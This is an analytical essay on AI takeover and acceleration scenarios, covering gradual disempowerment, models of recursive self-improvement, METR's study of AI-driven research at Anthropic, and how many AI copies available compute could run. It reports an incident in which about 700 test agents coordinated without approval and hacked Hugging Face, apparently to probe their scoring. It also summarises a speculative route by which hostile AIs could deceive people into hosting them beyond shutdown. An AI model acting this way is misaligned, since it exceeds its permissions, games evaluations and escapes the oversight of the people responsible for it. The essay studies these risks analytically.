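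Laws can also improve through failures small enough to survive. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices fell and recovered within minutes, and automated trading seems to have played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions that can respond like this to many kinds of shock, because they think AI's social effects are harder to predict than its technical progress. They point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society.

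Safety researchers would benefit too, since they could experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing what such systems might do. LeCun compares this to the jet engine. Engineers made jet engines safe by adjusting the designs over decades, not by discovering a general principle, and making the engines better also made them more reliable.

This depends on early failures being visible, survivable and similar to later ones, and on people acting on what they learn. In *AI 2027*, the warning comes in time, but the committee carries on.

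The gradualists' arguments also conflict with each other. LeCun's police force helps only if the people who need protection adopt it promptly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. Their newsletter mentions that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. An institution that is slow to use AI for ordinary work may be just as slow to use it for defence, while attackers can use it without waiting for institutional approval. This may be why Narayanan, in a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, recommends promoting the spread of AI as well as making society more resilient.

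### A slower route to the same place

Yudkowsky and Soares think none of this changes the outcome. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say their predictions "are about endpoints, not pathways". AI might become dangerous in six months, if today's systems prove to be decent researchers when they think for long enough. Or the field might wait six years for some insight that takes another six to mature. In either case, they argue, AI keeps improving, and people can't improve themselves indefinitely to keep up.

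More and more power would then pass to AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares place the point of no return at when some group of them could take the planet's resources for itself. After that, people do well only if something in the group cares deeply about them. It doesn't matter whether the group is one system or a million, or whether it took a week or forty years to reach that position.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks slowness is enough by itself. It is weaker against LeCun, who thinks people would use the time to learn how to build systems that behave well. The disagreement is about whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it, because goals learned in training may not hold outside it, and a system that could take over would face a situation that no earlier system had. LeCun calls it ridiculous to suppose that one small mistake would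 kill everyone, and he is surely right while AI systems are weak. When a jet engine failed, engineers could study the wreckage and build another, but the worry is that with stronger AI systems, people may make a mistake they can no longer correct.

The reply also assumes that people let the systems reach that position. On a slow path, people would have many chances to stop, and Yudkowsky and Soares are themselves asking governments to take one of those chances.

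### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might give up the control that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AI systems taking from them. Its argument doesn't require a capability jump, a secret project or an AI system that seeks power. Even if each system did just what its owner wanted, people as a whole could still lose control of what happens to them.

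Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, the state and culture serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these systems have always needed people to run them. In the American economy, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers receive about 60 per cent of income. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and can pay for it because other people find the customer's own work useful.

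If AI does people's jobs better and more cheaply, most of the money paid for that work no longer goes to workers. Companies that insist on human supervision lose business to those that don't. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but face few equivalent costs for AI. Young people have less reason to spend years learning a skill that a machine may soon have. These incentives can produce the overall result even if nobody wants it.

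The same thing could happen to governments. A state that relies on taxing workers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content, but it would have much less need to if its revenue came from taxing AI companies instead. AI might also give the state more influence over what its citizens believe. People normally use politics to protect themselves from economic change, and public opinion to correct their politicians. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken all of these protections at once, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits influencing politicians and the public.

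Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, perhaps through state payments or shares in companies, but lose their say in what the economy is for. Output grows quickly and the usual statistics look excellent. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that making each AI system obey its designers wouldn't be enough.

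Christiano's position shows how much this case differs from the older dispute about speed. He has done more than almost anyone to defend the view that takeoff will be gradual, yet in 2019 he too warned that gradual development could lead to a slow-rolling catastrophe.

### What gradualists can say in return

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the economic premise. They argue that when machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do, including some that don't exist today. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people could move to other tasks in the past because each machine did only a narrow range of things. A calculator still needed someone to decide which sum to do, but AI may eventually be able to do that too. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor,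 likewise argues that their comparison with earlier technologies understates how much superintelligent AI would change society.

People can hand over work without handing over control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take gradual disempowerment seriously but say that delegation alone doesn't amount to it. People may keep the right to make the important decisions, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when they have lost every realistic way to regain control. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide adds that resilience is as important for slow, diffuse harms as for catastrophes, and that people can intervene at many of the steps between an invention and its effects.

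Competition makes this harder but not impossible. Countries have kept minimum wages and safety rules even though employers elsewhere pay less and take more risks. Kulveit and colleagues could say that those rules date from a time when governments and employers needed workers and had to listen to them. That is partly true, but people have also won protection for groups whose labour nobody needed, including the very old and the severely disabled. It is hard to judge how well such protection would last in an economy that needed hardly any workers, because no such economy has existed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the mechanisms that the gradual scenarios themselves rely on.

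Before the loss is complete, people can at least check the conditions that Sienicki and Sienicki name. A hospital may keep the legal right to switch off the AI that runs its wards, but that right is of very little use if the hospital has dismissed everyone who knew how to run the wards without the AI.

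## Whether AI doing AI research would make progress explode

Gradual disempowerment can happen without AI progress speeding up, but most scenarios in which superintelligence arrives suddenly depend on AI speeding up progress by helping to build its own successor. Few people deny that this feedback loop exists. The *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 describes AI agents that write research code, run experiments and sometimes test ideas of their own, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. People disagree about whether the loop is strong enough to keep speeding itself up.

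### A model of the loop

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation that researchers now apply to AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to reach the same capability. Let *R* be research effort. Software then improves at this rate:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*b*) × *R*^*l*

The exponent *l* measures how much extra effort helps, and *b* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Their ratio, *r* = *l*/*b*, is the returns to research, or how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

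While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. But if AI does all of it, and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research effort it supplies, then *R* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*l*−*b*). As the software improves, that growth rate rises if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1, even though AI is doing all the research.

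The table shows how long each doubling takes, in months, if *b* is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| Returns to research | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| *r* = 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| *r* = 0.7 | 6 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 11.2 |

With *r* at 1.5, the waits between doublings shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. Real software would reach some limit first, but it could improve enormously before then. With *r* at 0.7, four doublings take nearly three years and the fifth takes more than another year.

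Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In this model, it follows only if *r* is above 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula for technology in general has the same form as the model, and its exponents give an *r* of about 0.3. The century of technological progress in a decade that they describe therefore requires research effort to grow for other reasons, such as the purchase of more chips.

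### Iron, computers and uranium

Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks AI doing AI research proves very little by itself. In Liron Shapira's podcast debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball pointed out that people use iron to make better iron, computers to make better computers and energy to get more energy. In his view, every general-purpose technology has helped to improve itself, which often sped up progress but never made it explode.

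Tegmark, an MIT physicist who wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely, replied that those loops had always included humans, who slowed them down. In a nuclear explosion, one uranium atom splits, then two, then four, then eight, without anyone having to act in between. He suggested that machines that think a hundred times faster than people and copy knowledge instantly might make more progress in a month than people would in a thousand years.

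The historical record supports Ball. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that steady progress takes more and more research effort, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. But Tegmark has identified what could change. Research effort in the steel industry grew slowly however good the steel became, because better steel doesn't produce more metallurgists. AI that could do research would be both the product and the researcher, so *R* can rise with *A*.

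Taking people out of the loop isn't enough to make progress explode, though. A small lump of uranium doesn't explode, because too many neutrons escape before they can split another atom. For an explosion, each split has to cause more than one further split on average. In the same way, progress in a fully automated laboratory would slow down if its *r* were 0.7. Ball is right that a loop doesn't prove progress will run away, though Tegmark is also right that we can't rule it out based on earlier loops.

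### Chips, training runs and the work AI can't do

The model treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI researchers need computing power as well as ideas. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. If a project takes five days of thinking and programming and five days of waiting for an experiment to run, AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only halve the total time.

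Eth and Davidson (2025) take this problem seriously but think there are ways round it. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, they argue that AI progress could keep accelerating even if nobody built any more chips. They look at how much past research improved AI software and conclude that the returns could be high enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. As software becomes more efficient, the same experiment needs less computing power, so the five-day wait could get shorter too.

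A companion paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, models how large the first speed-up would be and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. Both papers rely heavily on the same estimates, published by Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, so their agreement on *r* doesn't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

Some researchers who have written for Epoch suspect that chips will be a tighter limit. If experiments on small models reveal little about large ones, researchers will need bigger experiments as their models grow, and the savings from better software may disappear. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies changed their mix of staff and chips as relative prices changed, to see how easily one could replace the other, but the results were inconclusive. Whitfill and Anson Ho then argued in an Epoch newsletter that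 resolving the debate would require experiments.

Some improvements also help only in very large training runs. One group of researchers found that software for the initial training of language models became about 2.5 times more efficient a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. An automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips might therefore design excellent methods that it didn't have enough chips to use. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their companies were buying more chips every year and wanted such methods. If chips became scarce, researchers could look for methods that work in smaller runs.

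Delays also limit how fast progress can accelerate. In the model, better software speeds up research immediately, whereas *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay before a gain in capability speeds up research. Eth and Davidson note that training a system from scratch takes months. With *r* at 1.5, the fourth doubling should take about two months. If training the improved system alone takes three months, the doublings can't keep getting shorter unless training also gets faster or each new system brings a larger gain.

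AI may also be unable to do some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power for that process to almost nothing, training will still need about half as much as before. Progress would speed up sharply for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process.

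Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, goes further in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, calling the idea of an AI producing better and better AIs by itself "nonsense". He says it would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in real-world settings. The need for testing does limit anything that has to work outside a computer. But his point about hardware doesn't answer Eth and Davidson, who argue that software alone could improve very far on existing chips.

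### A calculation that comes out below the line

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) is the most careful attempt to join these pieces together. "Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for AI improving AI, but people use it so loosely that Cunningham and colleagues set it aside. They ask whether AI capabilities could keep accelerating if staff numbers and computing power stayed the same. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

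Their condition multiplies three quantities.

1. The returns to research, *r*.
2. How much AI capability rises when software becomes more efficient.
3. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger percentage improvement, and the acceleration sustains itself. The simple model assumed that doubling efficiency doubles research effort, which makes the second and third quantities cancel out. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure them.

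They set *r* to 1. AI software has been getting about three times more efficient each year, and the staff and chips used in research have each grown roughly threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. The history of the index suggests that doubling the computing power used to train a model adds about four and a half points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same amount.

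For the loop to sustain itself, those four and a half points have to double research effort, which is about 15 per cent more effort per point. So if Anthropic's research became 15 per cent more productive when its staff switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the loop would be just strong enough.

Nobody has measured this last quantity properly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a programming tool called Claude Code in February 2025. Studies from around then didn't clearly show that AI helped programmers, and a well-known one found it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff said its AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15. On these figures, the loop's strength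 is about 0.6, but it needs to be 1.

The true return may be lower still. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's answers are very likely too high. They also point out that research output rises by less than staff productivity, because research needs more than staff. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff time counts for only a third of research effort, the 9 per cent falls to about 3 per cent.

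A different value of *r* could reverse the result. The paper lists several estimates of how fast AI software improves, and the next table shows what each would mean if research effort still tripled every year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | *r* | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| Initial training, used in the paper | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
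| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

On the last row, a return of 9 per cent would be enough. Research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold lately, which would bring *r* back down. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months. But the table shows that the conclusion "not yet self-sustaining" depends on a number that researchers estimate at anywhere from under 1 to about 2.

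The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, but they say that chip shortages, the cost of good training data or AI using up the easy improvements first could prevent it. Politics could stop it too. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

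The calculation leaves out money. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better AI. This loop is slower than the research loop, but it is already operating for individual companies. AI progress could therefore keep accelerating even if the research loop stayed below 1, as long as investors and customers kept paying.

Even a loop above 1 might not lead to superintelligence. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as programming, mathematics and making software run faster. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to such tasks is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could produce systems that were extremely good at optimising code but mediocre at judging which research was worth doing. But they add that a narrow system might discover how to make AI much better at learning in general, for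 example by learning from far fewer examples.

### What the laboratories report

The figure AI companies quote most often is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic said that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code it merged into its software in May 2026. That shows a large change in how programmers work, but a company can produce much more code without making discoveries any faster. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda, and that no company reports systematically on how much of its progress comes from ideas that AI produced.

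In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they are hard for others to check. Yet Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models were not yet doubling the pace of progress. The two claims are compatible, because a system may lead the quarter of the work that is easiest to hand over while something else limits the pace.

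OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI also reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam examined OpenAI's results on real research tasks and saw no upward trend. OpenAI is aiming for a full AI researcher by March 2028.

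AI systems have done less well in outside tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but they suggest that the agents were worse at judgement than at programming. Wen's survey of published experiments, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concludes that AI systems can make and retain useful changes to themselves, and occasionally get better at making such changes. It found no reliable evidence that this self-improvement speeds up.

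### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far came in November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main finding was that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores include models that Anthropic hadn't released, so somebody who looked only at its public models could have missed much of the change.

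METR is confident that Anthropic didn't get this speed-up by increasing its training compute faster than before. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

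The size of the speed-up is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where a narrow acceleration would show up first.

The 80 per cent estimate is harder to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said publishing the details would show other companies how to go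 faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Such a company benefits if people believe its AI is building better AI. But the finding also went against Anthropic's interests, because it suggested that the company had been slow to recognise a danger it had promised to watch for.

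Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The day before, it had said it didn't think its newest released model had done so, though it wasn't certain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based its decision that the threshold had been met on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models.

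Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the test scores show. Those using its best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such answers are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. But a twelvefold gain can be consistent with a doubled pace. If staff time has a third of the weight in research effort, making staff 12 times as productive raises total effort only about 2.3 times.

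### Ahead of the story, for now

*AI 2027* has its fictional company doing research at 1.5 times the normal speed in early 2026 and 3 times the normal speed in early 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's result puts Anthropic several months ahead of that timeline. He thinks a simple extrapolation leads to fully automated AI research within a year.

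The two figures measure slightly different things. The scenario's figure covers only training methods and compares their progress with research done without AI. METR's figure compares the growth of test scores with their growth in earlier years, and those scores also rise because companies use more chips. If AI doesn't speed up chip purchases, progress in training methods must have sped up more than the growth in scores, which supports Mowshowitz's case. But the wide range of estimates weakens his case, since a speed-up of 1.4 would put Anthropic behind the scenario.

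His extrapolation is the weaker part. After the pace of progress doubles once, it may double again or stay at the new level. When AI first takes over a large share of research, the pace can jump even if *r* is well below 1, because the laboratory suddenly has much more research effort. The slowdown comes later, as improvements get harder to find. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of them. One year of faster progress, during which the company was also adding computing power, fits the start of either an explosion or a growth spurt that soon fades.

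For the same reason, METR's result doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues. They asked whether progress would go on accelerating with the same staff and chips, which METR didn't test. (Cunningham and Whitfill both work at METR, so the two studies aren't entirely independent.)

### The measurement that would decide it

The most useful number would be how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI improves by one point and nothing else changes, which Cunningham and colleagues had to guess. A company could measure this by randomly assigning research teams either its newest model or the previous one and giving every team the same number of chips. After a few months, it would compare how much each group had reduced the cost of training a model to a given standard. Counting lines of code or asking the teams how productive they felt would not be an adequate substitute.

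If the company also gave half the teams in each group twice as many chips, it would learn how much limited computing power was holding them back. If the newer model helped a great deal when chips were plentiful but hardly at all when they were scarce, that would support the critics who expect a compute bottleneck. A similar benefit in both cases would support Eth and Davidson.

The company would need to repeat the trial with each new model, because the trend matters more than any single result. It would also have to publish how fast its software was becoming more efficient and how it divided its research budget between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, since outsiders can't estimate *r* without those figures. With *r* at 1, a rise in the gain from 6 per cent a point to 9 and then 12 over three generations of models would be a strong warning, even though all three results are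 below 15. A fall from 9 to 6 to 4 would mean the loop was weakening, however much of the code AI was writing.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that randomised trials of this kind are expensive. As a cheap substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

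## What a new system could use on its first day

However fast research goes, the laboratory ends up with only a file and some machines to run it on. To change society within days or weeks, the new system would also need money, access to other people's software, factories or robots, legal authority and people's trust. Whether it gets these depends a good deal on whether it obeys its owner. An obedient system can draw on everything the owner has, including bank accounts, contracts and staff. If the owner is trying to switch the system off, it can use only what it can take and keep. Someone describing a sudden arrival can easily make the mistake of giving a rogue system resources that only an obedient one would have.

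### Several hundred million copies

Computing power is the resource most likely to be available on the first day, because nobody can train a powerful system without it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could overpower humanity through numbers even if no single copy was smarter than a person. Training a system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it for a while, so whoever trains the first human-level AI already has the machines to run an enormous number of copies.

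Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated how much computing human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He supposes that the first such system appears around 2036 and can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He assumes that training it takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years, so the computing used for training could run some 300 million copies for a year. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

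Both inputs are guesses. Karnofsky assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. The central estimate itself would have given him 30 million copies. But he also chose a fairly low figure for training compute, to match an early arrival date, and a higher one would give more copies. He regards the total as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more machines and look for ways to run more copies on each machine.

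In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He adds that the physical world or other software may respond too slowly for the copies to use all that speed.

### A smaller sum for language models

The same sum for a language model doesn't require knowing how big the model is. Let *N* be its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and let *D* be the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6*ND* operations. Generating a token takes about 2*N*, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains. In the time that training took, the same machines could therefore generate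 this many tokens:

6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D*

The size of the model cancels out. A bigger model costs more to run, but its developer needed more machines to train it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the developer trained the model on 30 trillion tokens over 100 days, and that each "worker" produces 10 tokens a second. The same machines can generate 90 trillion tokens in 100 days. That is about 10 million a second, enough for roughly one million workers. Each would produce words about three times as fast as people talk, and could run day and night.

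A million workers for 100 days do about 285,000 years of work. That is a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, because he assumed a system that needs far more computing power to train relative to what it needs to run. To reach his total at 10 tokens a second, the developer would have to train on about 33 quadrillion tokens instead of 30 trillion.

Even a million is an overestimate for most real work, because current models solve hard problems by first writing out long chains of reasoning. If nine in ten tokens go to reasoning, the machines can support only 100,000 workers at the original pace.

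Memory reduces the number further. To produce each token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of everything the model has read so far in that task. One fetch of the parameters can serve many users, but each user has a separate record, which grows with the task. Epoch AI estimated how much text about 3.4 million of Nvidia's newer chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. If the model read 8,000 tokens for each 1,000 it wrote, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens to read, they could produce 6 billion, and with 128,000, 500 million. An agent that has to keep track of a large project can therefore need forty times as much chip time per token as one that answers short questions.

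The developer also has customers, and will want to train its next model. The table adds these assumptions one at a time.

| Illustrative assumption | Workers at once |
|---|---|
| The machines do nothing but write | 1,000,000 |
| Nine-tenths of the writing is reasoning | 100,000 |
| Each task involves 128,000 tokens of material, not 8,000 | 2,500 |
| Customers and new training runs take half the machines | 1,250 |

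With 25,000 tokens of material per task, the last figure would be 15,000. These numbers are rough, and the reductions partly overlap because long reasoning also fills up memory. Engineers also keep finding ways to improve efficiency. A small model can predict the next few tokens for the large one to check, which Epoch AI estimates raises output by 60 to 100 per cent.

Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026 (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*). The company was also serving paying customers, so it could have run more agents than this, and the total number of copies of Claude was higher. But 30,000 is about 3 per cent of the million in the simple sum, and well below the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in *AI 2027*.

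None of this refutes the copying argument. A thousand workers, each better than the best human scientist and sharing everything they learn, would still make an extraordinary laboratory. But Karnofsky's argument relies on an AI population comparable to humanity's, and a thousand workers would be much less able to take over the work of a whole economy in their first month.

### Machines that already have users

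In Bostrom's hardware overhang, computers are cheap and plentiful by the time somebody has the missing idea, but in 2026 they are neither. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. It calls the demand figures highly uncertain, but they fit what chipmakers report. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, plans to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, its customers are still asking for more.

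A company can use its own machines even when computing power is scarce. If AI researchers were worth more to it than its customers, it could turn the customers away, and an obedient superintelligence might well be worth losing them. To expand beyond its own machines, the company would have to outbid everybody else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so there is a lot to bid for. Their share is rising, because OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

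Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the economics of advanced AI, pointed out in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023) that anyone who has a piece of software can copy it freely but has to pay for every unit of hardware. He also noted that a developer could use some of its machines to train a larger AI instead of running more copies of the existing one. A company that wanted both a huge AI workforce and a rapid succession of better systems would have to divide its chips between them.

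### Reaching other people's systems, and holding on to them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack.

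The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also paused some training.

This is strong evidence that AI agents can reach outside systems without permission, and that hundreds of them can coordinate without a person organising them. Sceptics could previously call both claims speculative. It also matters that the developer took about a week to learn what its own systems had done.

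The incident is much weaker evidence that agents could keep resources once people were trying to take them back. During those few days, nobody at OpenAI was fighting the agents for control of the machines, closing their accounts or cutting off the power. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, so we can't learn much from the attack about a system trying to build up a lasting supply of money and machines. The agents had also been given hacking tasks, though not against that target.

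In an appendix that he calls necessarily speculative, Karnofsky describes how a large population of hostile AI systems could find somewhere safe from shutdown. He thinks they could persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting servers and buying property for them. The authorities would struggle to spot the danger because the property would officially belong to a human. From there, the systems could recruit more people and earn more money, until governments hesitated to attack.

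He thinks restricting AI to a small part of the world's machines might not help. A system that escaped would then have little competition for the rest, a situation he says Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The chip shortage weakens this argument for now. When somebody is paying for nearly every machine, an escaped copy has to displace paid work, and the customer may notice. The argument would be stronger in a world that had banned advanced AI but kept the chips.

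### Chips, power and robots

Better software can spread in an afternoon, but more chips have to be made in factories that take years to build. Even if a new system designed a much better chip, it would have to wait for someone to manufacture it. Chips also need memory, which Epoch AI found in May 2026 had grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

Electricity may be a tighter limit. A Stanford course page puts the growth of chip production at 45 per cent a year, network connections at 35 per cent, memory bandwidth at 28 per cent and energy capacity at 15 per cent. Since AI computing needs all of these together, the page concludes that total capacity can grow only as fast as energy does. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025. A developer that uses only a small share of the energy supply can grow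 much faster than the total by taking power that would have gone elsewhere. Even this growth takes longer than a day, and it gets harder as the developer's share increases.

Robots are further behind. A superintelligence could improve the software of existing robots overnight, but it would have only as many robots as people had already built. Each additional robot would need motors, batteries and a factory to assemble it. In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, it would take more than 400 years to build one for each of the world's roughly five billion people of working age. If production doubled every year, it would take about nine years. So even if a robot economy grew very fast by historical standards, that growth would add almost nothing to what a new system could use in its first weeks.

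At first, the system would need people to do its physical work. It could give them excellent instructions, as Agent-5 does in the scenario, but they would have to be willing to follow them. Its physical power would therefore depend on what it could pay, what it had the authority to order and whether anyone believed it.

### Money, legal authority and trust

An obedient system can spend its owner's money. Karnofsky thinks the copies could also earn a great deal, since each might have the skills of a scientist, a software engineer or a financial trader. Together they might soon have a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. Some of that income would take time, because a new drug earns nothing until it has passed its trials. Trading is quicker, but a million copies all buying the same bargain will push up its price.

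Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that AI systems don't need wages to make them work, so their earnings would probably go to their owners. A system could do billions of dollars' worth of work and have no money of its own to spend. It might hide some of the money or persuade somebody to hold it, but keeping that money would depend on not getting caught.

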